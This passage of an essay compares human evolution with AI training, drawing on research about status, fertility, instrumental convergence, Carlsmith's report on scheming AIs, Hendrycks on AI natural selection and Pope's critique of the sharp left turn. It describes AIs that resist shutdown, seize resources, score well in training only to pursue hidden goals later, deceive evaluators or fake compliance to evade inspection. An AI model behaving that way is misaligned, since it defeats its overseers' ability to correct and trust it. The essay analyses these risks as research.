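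Much less is known about women. Von Rueden and Jaeggi studied only men and call women's status an open field of research. *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*, an account of long-running research among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, describes women's competition for status as less overt than men's but equally important. Tsimane men who can win fights, or who have a reputation for skill or good character, tend to have more births within marriage and more affairs, but only a good reputation is also associated with fewer child deaths.

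### Do rich people have more children now?

Vining's *Social versus reproductive success* (1986) discussed the puzzle that the relationship seemed to have reversed in modern cities. He found one exception, the generation who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Evolutionary researchers had mostly cited that generation.

In *Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies*, Pérusse (1993) found no correlation between French-Canadian men's status and the number of children they had. He also estimated how many children they could potentially have fathered, based on how often they had sex, and status accounted for as much as 62% of the variance in that estimate. He concluded that high-status men would have had considerably more children without contraception and monogamy. On this account, status still brought men more sex, as it had brought their ancestors,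 but no longer more children.

Later studies separated income from education, which older measures of social standing had combined, and found that the two have opposite effects on how many children men have. Nettle and Pollet (2008), in *Natural Selection on Male Wealth in Humans*, used a survey that has followed people born in Britain in one week of March 1958. They counted the children these people had by age 46, when nearly all of them had finished having children. Men whose income was one standard deviation above average had 0.10 standard deviations more children than average, while women whose income was that far above average had 0.18 standard deviations fewer. Both men and women with more education had fewer children.

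Richer men had more children almost entirely because fewer of them were childless. Having 2.7 times the income was associated with less than half the odds of being childless for men, but more than twice the odds for women. Among fathers, income made no significant difference to the number of children, and richer men were not significantly more likely to remarry.

Nettle and Pollet found that the effect averaged 0.13 in three industrial countries, 0.24 in three historical farming populations and 0.63 in two Kenyan societies where men can have several wives. They compared these averages with 995 comparable figures that biologists have published for traits in wild populations of other species. The industrial average falls close to the middle of those figures, and the Kenyan average would be in the top tenth. However, the Kenyan average comes from two small studies and is well above what von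 Rueden and Jaeggi found in their larger collection.

Hopcroft (2022) lists studies from the United States, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Finland that also found that higher-income men have more children and higher-income women have fewer. The findings for women are hard to interpret because mothers often work fewer hours, so having children can lower a woman's income. Nettle and Pollet measured income after the children were born and left out people with no earnings, including homemakers.

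Newer data suggest that the pattern for women is changing. Kolk (2023), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, added up the working-life incomes of Swedes born between 1940 and 1970. Richer men had more children in every cohort, while the relationship for women gradually changed from negative to positive. Kolk explains in a summary of the research, *Income and fertility*, that women with little or no income had the most children among those born in the 1940s and the fewest in later cohorts. These incomes include parental leave and child allowances, which people receive because they have children. Without these benefits, the relationship for women turns positive only in the youngest cohorts.

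*Positive effects of his and her income on first births* (Gil-Hernández, Vignoli and colleagues, 2026) used twenty years of tax records from Tuscany, Italy, to measure people's income before they became parents, so the children could not have caused it. Higher income made a first birth more likely for both men and women, and married couples with two high earners were the most likely to become parents. But first births don't show how many children people end up having.

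Income may also matter more than it used to in whether men marry. The Institute for Family Studies' *More Babies for the Rich* reports that income explained 2.5% of the variance in whether American men born between 1890 and 1910 had ever married, and about 20% for men born in 1973.

Men's status in these countries is therefore still correlated with reproduction, but only weakly. In the twentieth century, many women with successful careers tended to have fewer children. Neither pattern suggests that people pursue status in order to have descendants. A man who wanted money for that purpose would keep having children as he became richer, but the British fathers with high incomes had about as many children as those with low incomes.

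### Did evolution give people a concept of status?

People can gain status in very different ways, such as owning cattle, publishing papers or winning at chess, and some of the careers they plan decades ahead have existed for only a generation. Eli Tyre, a writer on AI risk, thinks this undermines the argument that genes can attach desires only to things close to the senses, such as sweetness, because status is abstract and people use all their intelligence to get it.

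Tyre contrasts the desire for status with men's sexual tastes. A man who learns that an attractive woman is infertile usually finds her just as attractive, as one would expect if he were responding to particular features of her body. Status has no similar set of features. People work for prestige on internet forums where nobody ever sees their face, so they can't simply be responding to how long others look at them. Tyre infers that evolution somehow connected people's planning to a concept of status that each person has to learn.

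Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain for clues about how to make AI safe, thinks an inborn drive to be liked or admired would explain the same behaviour more simply. In his account, this drive rewards people when they believe that someone else feels good while thinking about them. Through a general ability to learn, they then work out what leads to this reward. The drive starts with people in the same room and extends to situations that the brain represents in a similar way, such as receiving praise online.

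Byrnes imagines a boy who wants to sit with the popular children at lunch and, at dinner, dreams of becoming a film star. An observer would say he is seeking status both times. But the boy may never have connected the two wishes, and his brain needn't contain a concept that covers both. Similarly, someone could want meat on some days and vegetables on others without having a general idea of eating.

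Jacob Cannell doubts that people need a separate drive for status. He thinks they want status because of a more general drive for what AI researchers call empowerment, which is roughly how many different futures an agent can bring about through its actions. A billionaire has much more empowerment than a prisoner. A child with this drive would explore, play, quickly learn what money is for and later discover that other people's respect is useful. Cannell thinks capable AI systems will need a similar drive, because the real world rarely provides a score to learn from.

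Byrnes objects that some social motives make no sense as ways to gain influence. For example, people take revenge because they strongly desire it, sometimes sacrificing everything else they want. Cannell replies that revenge results from planning while angry, and he accepts that anger is inborn. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how many inborn drives people have.

The three accounts predict different things when admiration, standing and influence come apart.

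| Situation | A concept of status (Tyre) | A drive to be admired (Byrnes) | A drive for influence (Cannell) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fame on an anonymous forum | Attractive, because it is standing in a group | Attractive, because people think well of you | Attractive only if it gives you influence |
| A chatbot that flatters you | Unattractive once you know it gives you no standing | Attractive if it feels enough like admiration | Unattractive unless it is useful |
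| Secret control of a large company | Less attractive than public control | Less attractive than public control | At least as attractive as public control |

Internet fame fits all three explanations fairly well, so it isn't much of a test. The chatbot is a better test, and Byrnes himself suggests that people might become addicted to digital friends who flatter them. All three have trouble explaining why people level up a video game character that nobody else sees, though people could be doing it because they like making progress, which has nothing to do with status.

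Critics also complain that status is too vague a concept for Tyre's purpose. If a man spends the evening with friends, we can say afterwards that he was seeking status among them, and if he works late instead, we can say he was seeking it through a promotion. Biologists defined inclusive fitness without asking what people want, so they can check whether people maximise it. Nobody has defined status independently of what people want, and people may seem to pursue it so reliably because "status" has come to mean whatever social goals they pursue.

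An advantage of Byrnes's account is that genes would have to specify less. They would only need to build a reaction to other people's feelings, which any child encounters in the first weeks of life, and the child could learn the rest. Children get no such early feedback about their inclusive fitness.

Tyre's example is encouraging for AI in one way, because it suggests that a crude process can produce an agent that competently pursues something abstract, even in unfamiliar settings. But evolution didn't choose status in advance and then instill it. An AI developer needs an agent to pursue a particular goal, so it isn't enough for the agent to reliably adopt a different one. Tyre says his example doesn't show that evolution made humans want what it selected for, or that the task will be easy for AI developers.

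### Why power helps with almost any goal

An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve other goals. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents with very different final goals would have reasons to adopt many of the same instrumental goals, including staying in operation, acquiring resources, becoming more capable and protecting their final goals from being changed by others. Ten million pounds, for example, would help both someone trying to cure malaria and someone trying to win a yacht race. Nick Bostrom developed the point a few years later and called it instrumental convergence.

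An agent reaches a fork in a corridor. The left branch leads to one prize, and the right branch leads to a hall where the agent can choose one of three others. If the agent is equally likely to want any of the four prizes, there is a 75% chance that it wants one in the hall, so it will usually go right. An agent that doesn't yet know which prize it will want should also go right. Money and influence are like the hall because they keep more outcomes within reach.

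The 75% figure depends on the agent being equally likely to want each prize. Designers don't choose goals at random, and some goals give an agent little reason to seek power. An agent that only has to book a table for dinner would gain almost nothing by taking over the restaurant, and doing so would take a lot of effort. People will also resist an agent that grabs resources. Instrumental convergence is therefore strongest for agents with ambitious goals, long time horizons and a good chance of getting away with it.

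### Would machines lack the urge to dominate?

The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun think people worry about AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019) defines intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, but intelligence does not supply the goal itself. People associate intelligence with dominance because it helped our primate ancestors rise in rank and reproduce. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

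Zador and LeCun support this with examples of other intelligent animals. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, while males often fight because only the strongest mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, but males sometimes fight over females. Zador and LeCun conclude that dominance-seeking has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

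The elephants show that an animal can be intelligent without wanting to dominate others. The evidence on men's status also fits the idea that selection produced much of human ambition. A machine without that evolutionary history has no obvious reason to enjoy being obeyed or to feel humiliated when someone else gets the credit.

But an agent can seek power without enjoying it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell's usual example is a robot told to fetch coffee. It has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because then it couldn't fetch the coffee. It needs only a goal and enough understanding to see what would prevent it from reaching that goal, not a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun show that machines lack one source of power-seeking, but their argument doesn't deal with this other source.

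They also assume that an AI will have the goals that people set for it. If training can leave an agent with a different goal, the agent may have instrumental reasons to seek power that its makers never considered. Byrnes and Cannell discuss a developer who rewards an AI for curiosity and for increasing the developer's bank balance, which no animal evolved a drive to do. Cannell points out that once the AI became more capable than people, its best strategy would probably be to take control of the account.

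Zador and LeCun don't mention that a machine that had never evolved wouldn't automatically care about people, even if it didn't resent them. Natural selection gave people affection, guilt and a sense of fairness along with rivalry. Byrnes argues that an AI could invent better solar cells without any of these. He and Cannell agree that developers would have to build in something like empathy on purpose, and Byrnes doubts that they will know how.

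### When training rewards getting hold of resources

AI training is also a kind of selection, and it could produce a drive for power without any competition for mates. Richard Ngo, Lawrence Chan and Sören Mindermann argue that if training often rewards an agent for acquiring resources, the agent may come to want resources for their own sake.

Suppose developers train an agent on a hundred games, each with a different way of winning. In one the agent has to capture a flag and in another it has to cross a river, but in ninety of them it does better if it first collects gold. Training therefore strengthens the agent's liking for gold in ninety games, but its liking for any particular way of winning in only one, even though no developer decided that it should like gold.

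During training, an agent that likes gold behaves much like one that collects gold only to win. They behave differently in a new game where gold is useless and heavy to carry. The agent that wants to win drops the gold once it understands this, while the other keeps it. Keeping the gold would be goal misgeneralisation, with an instrumental goal as the proxy.

People's attitude to money may be similar. Coins are less than 3,000 years old, so hardly anyone thinks evolution gave people an inborn wish for them. People learn that money helps with nearly everything, and some keep accumulating it long after they have any use for more. But the example is imperfect, because wealth also brings admiration.

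How likely this is for an AI depends on its training. Developers can include games in which hoarding gold loses points, or penalise an agent for taking more than a task requires. An agent that understands each game perfectly also gains nothing from an extra liking for gold, just as the simulated bird with good foresight gained nothing from a liking for variety. But agents begin training with little understanding, and a liking they acquire early may last after they stop needing it. Competition among AI systems could also favour a similar drive, even if no developer rewarded it.

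### If power is a drive, a means, or both

If people seek power only because of drives that evolved among competing primates, we can learn little about machines from human ambition. Zador and LeCun would then be right to expect machines to have no ambition unless something in their training produced it. Developers could look for training tasks that reward acquiring resources and change those tasks.

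If power is only an instrumental goal, designed agents could seek it even though they have no primate ancestors. An agent's interest in power would depend on its other goals and on how well it understood the world, so it could become more ambitious as it became more capable, even if its other goals stayed the same. But it would seek power only as long as power was useful for those goals. Developers could reduce this ambition by giving agents modest tasks with a clear end, provided that the agents adopted those tasks as their goals.

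Cannell's account lies between these two, because he thinks any capable learner needs a wish for influence. If he is right, machines will be ambitious in the way humans are. On Byrnes's account, machines would seek admiration only if someone built in that drive, though they could still find money and influence useful.

People probably seek power both for its own sake and as a means to other goals. A politician may love applause and also need votes to pass a law. If a trained agent had both motives, removing one would leave the other. Suppose developers give such an agent a small task, expecting that it won't need extra computers. If training has made it want computers for their own sake, it will still try to get them. If the developers train away that desire but later give the agent an ambitious goal, it may work out that more computers would help.

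## Would longer selection produce agents that do want to multiply?

The gap between what selection favours and what people want could be temporary. Reliable contraception has existed for only a few generations, so selection has had little time to respond to it. If some people want more children than others, and their children tend to share that desire, people who want large families will make up more of each generation. Birth rates would then recover. But these people might still not want to spread their genes, because people have large families for many reasons.

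### Do children inherit a wish for large families?

Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, add inheritance to the method the United Nations uses for its population projections. That method assumes that once a country's birth rate has fallen, it varies around a fixed long-term average. Collins and Page replace this assumption with a formula that animal breeders use:

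change in f per generation = h² (θ − f)

Here f is the average number of children per woman, θ is the average size of the family that a child grows up in, and h² is heritability, the share of the variation in a trait that comes from genetic differences.

The two averages differ because large families contain more of the children. If one couple has one child and another has three, the average family has two children, but the average child grows up in a family with 2.5. With a heritability of 0.3, the next generation would have 0.15 more children per family (0.3 × 0.5), for an average of 2.15. Collins and Page assume a spread of family sizes for which θ is always exactly one more than f, so birth rates in their model rise by 0.3 children per woman every thirty years.

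Europe's fertility rate was about 1.6 in 2015, so this formula predicts a rate of about 2.45 by 2100. Collins and Page's full simulation gives 2.46, compared with 1.83 under the United Nations method. For the world as a whole, they project 2.21 children per woman instead of 1.82, and 12.4 billion people instead of 11.3 billion. The United Nations has since lowered its projection, and in 2024 it expected the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the 2080s.

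Fertility is heritable even though selection tends to use up genetic differences that affect reproduction. New conditions can give importance to genetic differences that previously had little effect on family size. For example, a woman's fondness for babies may strongly affect how many children she has once she can prevent pregnancy, though it makes little difference before then. Studies of Danish twins found almost no heritability of fertility before birth rates fell, and as much as 0.4 to 0.5 during the fall.

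The figure of 0.3 is a midpoint of modern estimates, and the true value could be lower. *Biological Consequences of Declining Human Fertility* cites an estimate of about 0.15, which would halve the speed of the recovery. The estimates in *Parents face quantity–quality trade-offs between reproduction and investment in offspring in Iceland* vary considerably from decade to decade. They also come from doubling the correlations between relatives, a method that can't separate the effects of genes from those of upbringing.

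More seriously, only inheritance can change birth rates in this part of the model. Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, point out that this implies steadily rising birth rates in every country that has completed the transition to small families. Birth rates in rich countries have not risen steadily over the past half-century. Collins and Page acknowledge that they assume no new shocks or ways of life that lower fertility, and they mention very attractive virtual reality as one that might. But people already control their fertility almost completely, so Collins and Page think a new influence could lower fertility only if it differed in kind from those that the growing part of the population has already withstood.

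### What if the children leave?

*Correlations in fertility across generations* (Kolk, Cownden and Enquist, 2014) models this competition between inheritance and new ways of life. In the model, people inherit preferences from their parents but can pick up a way of life from anyone. As Colleran explains, 80% of people in the simulations start with a hidden preference for a low-fertility life. When such a life becomes available, they adopt it and birth rates fall. If it is the only new way of life, the minority who don't want it have more children, and their descendants eventually take over. But birth rates can stay low if new ways of life keep appearing, because each one attracts some descendants of people who resisted the last.

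Arenberg and colleagues show that birth rates can stay low even without a stream of novelties, if enough children from large families choose to have small families. Suppose a group makes up 1% of a population of 1,000. The group has 1.5 children per adult, so it grows by half each generation, while everyone else has 0.8 children per adult.

| Generation | Population if all the group's children stay | Group's share | Population if 30% of them leave | Group's share |
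|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1% | 1,000 | 1% |
| 4 | 456 | 11% | 432 | 3% |
| 8 | 422 | 61% | 204 | 7% |
| 12 | 1,365 | 95% | 117 | 15% |
| 20 | 33,264 | Almost 100% | 85 | 31% |

If all the children stay, the group becomes a majority after eight generations, or about two centuries. If 30% of them join the rest of the population and have families of the usual size there, the group's share levels off near 36%. The group keeps 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05 children per member, so it still grows by 5% a generation, but those who leave add to the low-fertility majority. In this case, the whole population shrinks by more than nine-tenths before it slowly recovers.

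A slightly larger loss prevents the recovery altogether. When nobody joins the group from outside, it shrinks if

p × F < 1

where p is the share of its children who stay and F is the number of children per member. With F at 1.5, the tipping point is a loss of one child in three. If 40% leave, the group keeps only 0.9 children per member, and eventually it and everyone else decline together.

A high-fertility group can shrink even when other women's daughters join it. In another example from Arenberg and colleagues, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average and other women have 0.33. Four-fifths of the high-fertility women's daughters also have high fertility, as do a quarter of the other women's daughters. Mothers' and daughters' family sizes are strongly correlated, yet in the long run the population shrinks by about 1.3% a generation. A correlation between parents' and children's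 family sizes is therefore not enough to show that growth will return.

F may also fall. Arenberg and colleagues examined surveys from 48 mostly poorer countries, which account for about 60% of the world's births. In all but two, women born more recently had fewer children by age 30. They also divided Indian women into sixteen groups by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a city, and birth rates fell in every group. Religious Americans have larger families than other Americans, but family size fell by about 20% in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. The share of Americans who call themselves religious also fell, from 57% in 1988 to 43% in 2019.

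Galiani and Sosa (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Composition Beats Collapse*. In their model, parents decide how many children to have and how much effort to put into passing on their traditions. When they fit it to American and global data, religious groups with many children and few leavers persist and gain share, and the total population grows. In both papers, the outcome depends on how many children such groups have and how many they keep, but the papers differ on what those numbers will be. Old Order Anabaptists such as the Amish have so far kept both birth rates and retention high while living among people with small families. The genetic evidence can't show whether groups like them can do so for another eight generations, because that depends on culture.

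### Which humans would win?

If the high-fertility group does take over, its members might have large families because their faith commands it, because they love babies, or because they are careless with contraception. Collins and Page don't say which of these selection would favour, and the possible causes they list range from a preference for children to the ability to attract a mate. People with large families need not want to multiply by every available means. For example, a man who has ten children for religious reasons may consider sperm donation a sin.

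A heritable wish to spread one's genes, if it existed, could spread much faster than a love of babies. If a variant carried by one person in a million led its carriers to leave ten times as many copies as its rivals, it would reach half of the population after six generations, according to the formula for selection. But genes can't easily attach a wish to a concept that each child has to learn, so the variant may never appear. Clinics and courts would also get in its way, as they did with the Dutch donor who had 550 children.

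*Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AIs might behave well in training to gain power later, includes a thought experiment about much longer selection. He asks which of three kinds of humans, each with a counterpart among trained AIs, would dominate: those who value fitness itself, those who value something close to it, or those who pursue it as a means to other ends.

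| What the agent values | A person | A trained AI |
|---|---|---|
| The selection criterion itself | Wants as many copies of their genes as possible | Wants a high score |
| Something close to the criterion | Wants a house full of thriving children | Wants something that usually earned a high score in training |
| Something else, which meeting the criterion serves | Has many children so that their faith will rule the country | Scores well so that it can pursue its own goal after training |

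Carlsmith calls an AI of the last kind a schemer. One reason to expect schemers is that many different goals could lead an agent to scheme. An AI that wanted to fill the world with paper clips and an AI that wanted to prove theorems would both have reason to score well until their makers trusted them. This is another case of instrumental convergence, with a high score as the means. One reason to doubt that training would produce schemers is that a schemer has to keep working out that a high score serves its goal, whereas an AI that simply wants a high score can skip that step. Carlsmith put the chance of scheming at about 25% if developers use ordinary methods to train goal-directed AIs that are sophisticated enough to scheme.

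Carlsmith recognises that the comparison with humans is weak in places, and one difference is timing. Training usually ends before an AI goes into wide use, so a schemer can score well during training and then stop. Selection on humans continues, so if a religious dynasty takes power and its members then settle for small families, their genes start to become less common in the next generation. Longer selection therefore works against people who have many children only until they reach some other goal, but longer training doesn't necessarily work against a schemer that is waiting for training to finish.

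Human evolution also gives us no earlier case for testing the thought experiment. For almost all of history, people did not know that selection existed, so nobody could value fitness or use it as a means. But an AI that has read about machine learning can understand how developers are training it while they are still doing so.

### Competition between AI systems

Selection can also act on AIs outside training, as companies keep, copy and build on the models that do well in the market and drop the others. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that this is enough for natural selection, because AI systems vary, new ones resemble the ones they came from, and some leave more successors than others. He expects competition between companies and between armies to favour selfish traits, meaning traits that help an AI spread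 at others' expense, whether or not it intends to.

Suppose two firms sell AI agents that negotiate contracts. One firm's agents always tell the truth, while the other's mislead people when they can get away with it. If customers judge the agents only by the deals they bring back, they will buy the dishonest ones, and other developers will copy those agents, even if nobody wants AIs to be dishonest.

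Evolution produced kindness as well as selfishness, but Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would protect people. Under Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping relatives, and an AI's closest relatives would be other AIs. Animals also help those who can return the favour, but people may eventually have little to offer that an AI couldn't get more easily from another AI.

Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that this kind of selection looks more like domestication. Wolves became dogs because people preferred the tamer ones. Developers and customers can likewise choose docile, obedient AIs, and unlike natural selection, they can think ahead. Boudry and Friederich argue that even a ruthless market need not favour selfish AIs as long as intelligent people do the choosing. But they agree with Hendrycks that if AIs "went feral" and reproduced without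 human supervision, their evolution could be very dangerous.

Domestication also shows that an animal can become very numerous without wanting to multiply. Chickens are the most numerous birds in the world because people like eating them. Software can likewise be kept running because people like it, without needing any wish to survive. When OpenAI withdrew the model GPT-4o in August 2025, users who missed its warmth protested, and the company brought it back for paying customers within days.

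But breeders don't always get what they would choose on reflection. Farmers under pressure to sell cheap meat have bred chickens that grow so fast that many have trouble walking. People chose which birds to breed, but largely because of competition, they selected for fast growth. I think Boudry and Friederich are right that human choice can keep AIs from becoming selfish, and Hendrycks is right that people who are competing may not use it that way. If customers could check whether a negotiating agent had lied, different agents would spread.

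### When would selection favour AIs that help people?

Three mathematical papers from 2026 try to state the conditions more exactly. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) considers AIs that design their own successors. Humans decide how much computing power each program's successors receive, and this amount is the program's fitness. Random mutations make small changes that later mutations can roughly undo, but an AI could design a successor completely unlike itself. Harris therefore models the possible programs as a tree that branches forever and never returns to an earlier point.

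Fitness may not rise in this model, because a program's long-run success depends on how well its successors design their own. Suppose program A earns enough computing power for four successors, but each of its descendants earns half as much as its parent. Program B and its descendants each earn enough for two. After two generations A has eight descendants and B has four, but after four generations A has four and B has sixteen. If every program designed successors worse than itself, fitness could fall towards zero.

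Harris proves that fitness approaches the highest level the programs can reach if fitness has an upper limit and every AI has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" line of successors just like itself. Higher fitness would help people only as far as it reflected what they wanted. If programs gained computing power both through real ability and by fooling human evaluators, selection would favour both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks instead of by human judgement. That would remove the reward for winning over evaluators, although many things people want from an AI are hard to turn into such a task.

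Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, study AIs that must choose between finishing a task and following a rule. In each generation, all copies of an AI face the same situation, and only those that make the rewarded choice reproduce. If the environment rewards finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the others, a copy that always finishes the task has the best individual chance of reproducing. But a lineage made up only of such copies dies out the first time the environment rewards following the rule. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run finishes the task 80% of the time and follows the rule 20% of the time, matching how often the environment rewards each choice.

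This result could be good or bad for people. Selection favours AIs that never break a particular rule if people never reward breaking it, but favours AIs that break it one time in five if people reward violations that often. An AI can also learn such habits from experience, but later training that rewards only finished tasks can undo them. The result depends on all copies facing the same situation and on unrewarded copies leaving no successors. Experiments with small neural networks illustrate it, but Brennan and colleagues don't claim that these experiments show how large language models behave.

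*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies the same idea to AIs that can either help people or put all their resources into copying themselves. Helping uses resources, and if it benefits people in general, rival AIs share in whatever those people do in return. Mutual benefit is therefore not enough for selection to favour helpful AIs. But copies of one AI share weights and infrastructure, so they can all fail together, and people may then restore the AIs that have been helpful.

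Suppose a copy that helps people leaves two copies in a normal year, while a selfish one leaves three. Every fifth year a shared failure destroys all the copies, and people restore only the helpful ones.

| Behaviour of the lineage | Growth over five years |
|---|---|
| Always selfish | Dies out |
| Always helpful | 16-fold |
| Helpful 60% of the time | About 20-fold |

Selection favours the mixture here because helpfulness insures the lineage against the failure. But if half of the selfish copies can recover by themselves, a lineage that is always selfish grows about 40-fold, and any amount of helping slows its growth. The result is the same if people mistake half of the selfish copies for helpful ones and restore them. In Lo and Zhao's model, too, selection favours helping only if people are accurate enough about which AIs they restore and AIs can't easily restore themselves.

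Both conditions can erode. AIs that invest in their own recovery may outgrow those that rely on people, and if there are too many AIs, people can't restore enough of them to make helping worthwhile. Checking which AIs deserve help also takes effort, and people who leave the checking to others enjoy most of the benefits. Even when selection favours some helpfulness, that may not be enough for humans to survive. In the model, AIs that depend on humans for recovery can't drive them to extinction, because the AIs decline along with the people who would restore them.

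Lo and Zhao find that punishing selfish AIs works only within limits. If the penalty is too light, selfishness is still an advantage. If it is too heavy and the inspectors make mistakes, AIs that fake compliance or evade inspection may do better than AIs that comply. Once people lift the restrictions, helpfulness erodes unless something else keeps rewarding it.

None of these models requires an AI to want copies of itself. Harris sets intentions aside, and Lo and Zhao don't assume that AIs reason about human welfare. But the obstacles that kept evolution from giving animals a wish for descendants are much weaker for AIs. A language model learns what a copy is from its training text, and an AI that designs its successor could train it to want copies. Whether that wish would spread depends on who controls the computers. An AI that asked for more copies of itself might alarm the people who run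 it, so while they are in charge, selection could favour AIs that lack the wish or hide it. That pressure would not apply to an AI that could obtain its own computers.

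## Is training an AI enough like evolution for the comparison to hold?

The third premise is that AI training resembles evolution in one respect: a criterion outside the agent determines what the process keeps, and the agent doesn't automatically adopt that criterion as a goal. Training also differs from evolution in many ways, and how much the differences matter depends on what someone wants to conclude from the human case.

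Some writers use humans as proof that selection can produce an agent whose goals differ from what it was selected for. Others use humans to illustrate how that difference arises, or as evidence of how often AI training will fail. Predicting how often training will fail requires a much closer resemblance between training and evolution. Similarly, one plane crash proves that planes can crash, but using it to judge the risk of helicopters requires knowing how they differ from planes.

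### Genes build a learner, but training changes the network itself

Evolution shapes people's thoughts indirectly. It changes the genome over generations, the genome builds a brain with certain drives, and the brain then learns from experience for decades. Gradient descent directly changes the weights of the network that will later act.

Quintin Pope (2023) builds on this difference in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is Soares's prediction that an AI's abilities will at some point suddenly extend to many new fields, but its good behaviour will not. People who expect this often cite humans, who went from stone tools to rockets and condoms in very few generations.

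Pope attributes the human leap to culture, which let people pass on some of what they had learned. Without culture, nearly everything an animal learns dies with it, and only its genes are passed on. Pope assumes that a brain makes two updates a second and that a generation lasts 20 years, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per generation, compared with one for evolution. Even if only one part in 10,000 of that learning survives, culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes do. This estimate treats one brain update as equal to one evolutionary update, although Pope thinks brain updates are probably better.

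On this account, humans leapt ahead because evolution had been wasting nearly all of what brains learned. AI developers don't waste computing power on that scale, because they put most of it into training one large model rather than training billions of small ones and deleting each one. In one well-known experiment with a two-level process, the inner learner got only 10 to 40 times as much computing power as the outer process, and later researchers matched the experiment's results with almost no inner learning. Pope still thinks progress could become very fast if AIs do AI research, but he expects this to be less abrupt than the arrival of culture.

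Jan Kulveit disputes the biology in *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*. Animals already pass on much more than genes. For example, young monkeys can copy their parents, and beavers leave dams for the next generation. If passing on knowledge was so valuable, it is odd that animals left so much of the benefit unused. Kulveit suggests that humans may instead have stumbled on something specific. In that case, AIs might stumble on something too, and nobody knows enough about what happened with humans to rule this out.

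Pope answers that these older channels already carried as much as they could. A mother may teach her young to crack nuts, but if each generation can absorb only that much, the hundredth generation will know no more than the second. Human culture kept growing because each generation could add to it. This is a reasonable reply, but it doesn't explain why human culture could grow when other animals' couldn't, which Kulveit says we don't understand.

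Their dispute is mostly about how fast abilities grow. Pope could be right about that even if trained agents usually ended up with the wrong goals, so he makes a separate argument about goals.

### Did anyone train humans and then deploy them?

Pope disputes the usual account, in which evolution trained humans on the African savannah and then deployed them in a world of supermarkets and contraception, where their behaviour stopped matching what evolution had selected for. Every brain starts learning afresh at birth, so a forager and an office worker are like two networks that a developer trained with the same code on different data. We should expect them to behave differently. Goal misgeneralisation, by contrast, happens when a single trained system meets new situations.

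Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, finds little comfort in this. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn* (2023), he points out that if people's goals depend so heavily on what their brains learn from, an AI's goals will depend on its training data and conditions too. Developers change both with every new model. Pope sees this dependence as good news, because developers can influence an AI's goals by choosing the data and conditions.

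Some of the human evidence also comes from within single lives. The contraceptive pill went on sale in the United States in 1960, and many women who took it had grown up without it. They had learned in one environment and then encountered a new option, much as an AI does after release. But nothing in their upbringing had rewarded them for spreading their genes. They kept the wishes they had learned, which had never included fitness. Given Pope's objection, humans are therefore a poor example of an agent that learns one goal in training and pursues another after release, though they are still an example of an agent whose goals differ from what its ancestors were selected for.

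### Comparing training with a single human life

Steven Byrnes and Pope both think AI training is more like the learning a person does between birth and adulthood than like evolution. In Byrnes's version, the genome is like the code a developer writes, and evolution is like a research field that tries out different code. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, instead compares training to evolution, and human learning to what a language model picks up from its prompt.

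| In humans | In AI, according to Byrnes | In AI, according to Buckman |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Researchers trying out code and settings | Training by gradient descent |
| Learning during a lifetime | Training by gradient descent | Learning from examples in a prompt |

Buckman notes that, under a few assumptions, selection changes the average trait in the direction that raises fitness fastest, so in the long run evolution behaves like an inefficient form of gradient descent. His version of the comparison also fits the way models forget. Kulveit observed in 2023 that if someone explained a new idea to GPT-4 and then opened a new conversation, it no longer knew the idea. GPT-4 lost what it had learned when the conversation ended, as an animal does when it dies.

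But Byrnes's version has an important advantage for predicting what a network will want. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, while a brain has roughly 100 trillion connections. Genes can't set the connections one by one, so they influence what people want only indirectly, through drives and ways of learning. Gradient descent and everyday learning both change connections directly.

AI training can also be compared to learning within a human lifetime, with the brain's reward signals in place of the training score. In *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, Pope (2022) gives roughly 60% of the weight to evidence about how people acquire values during their lives, 4% to evidence from evolution, and the rest to other sources, such as economics and machine learning. In a later note, he moved much of the weight to results from machine learning. He argues that humans evolved only once, whereas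 billions of people have grown up with somewhat different brains and surroundings, and researchers can still study them. Their brains all have nearly the same design, so they aren't billions of independent tests, but they offer far more variety than the single case of human evolution.

Humans seem to do better on this comparison, because people's values have a lot in common with the experiences they have found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs probably doesn't want a future without dogs, and Pope doubts that such a person would get rid of dogs even after becoming enormously powerful.

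There is still a gap, because people don't try to maximise the reward signals in their brains. Pope imagines a button that would give you as much reward as your brain can produce but kill someone in your family. Most people wouldn't press it. They learned to love their family partly through reward, but they now care about the family, not the reward. An AI trained in a similar way might care about the people it helped in training and have no interest in its score. That would suit its makers if they had rewarded the right things, but an AI rewarded for pleasing people might care about pleasing them.

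### A designer who comes back after 100,000 years

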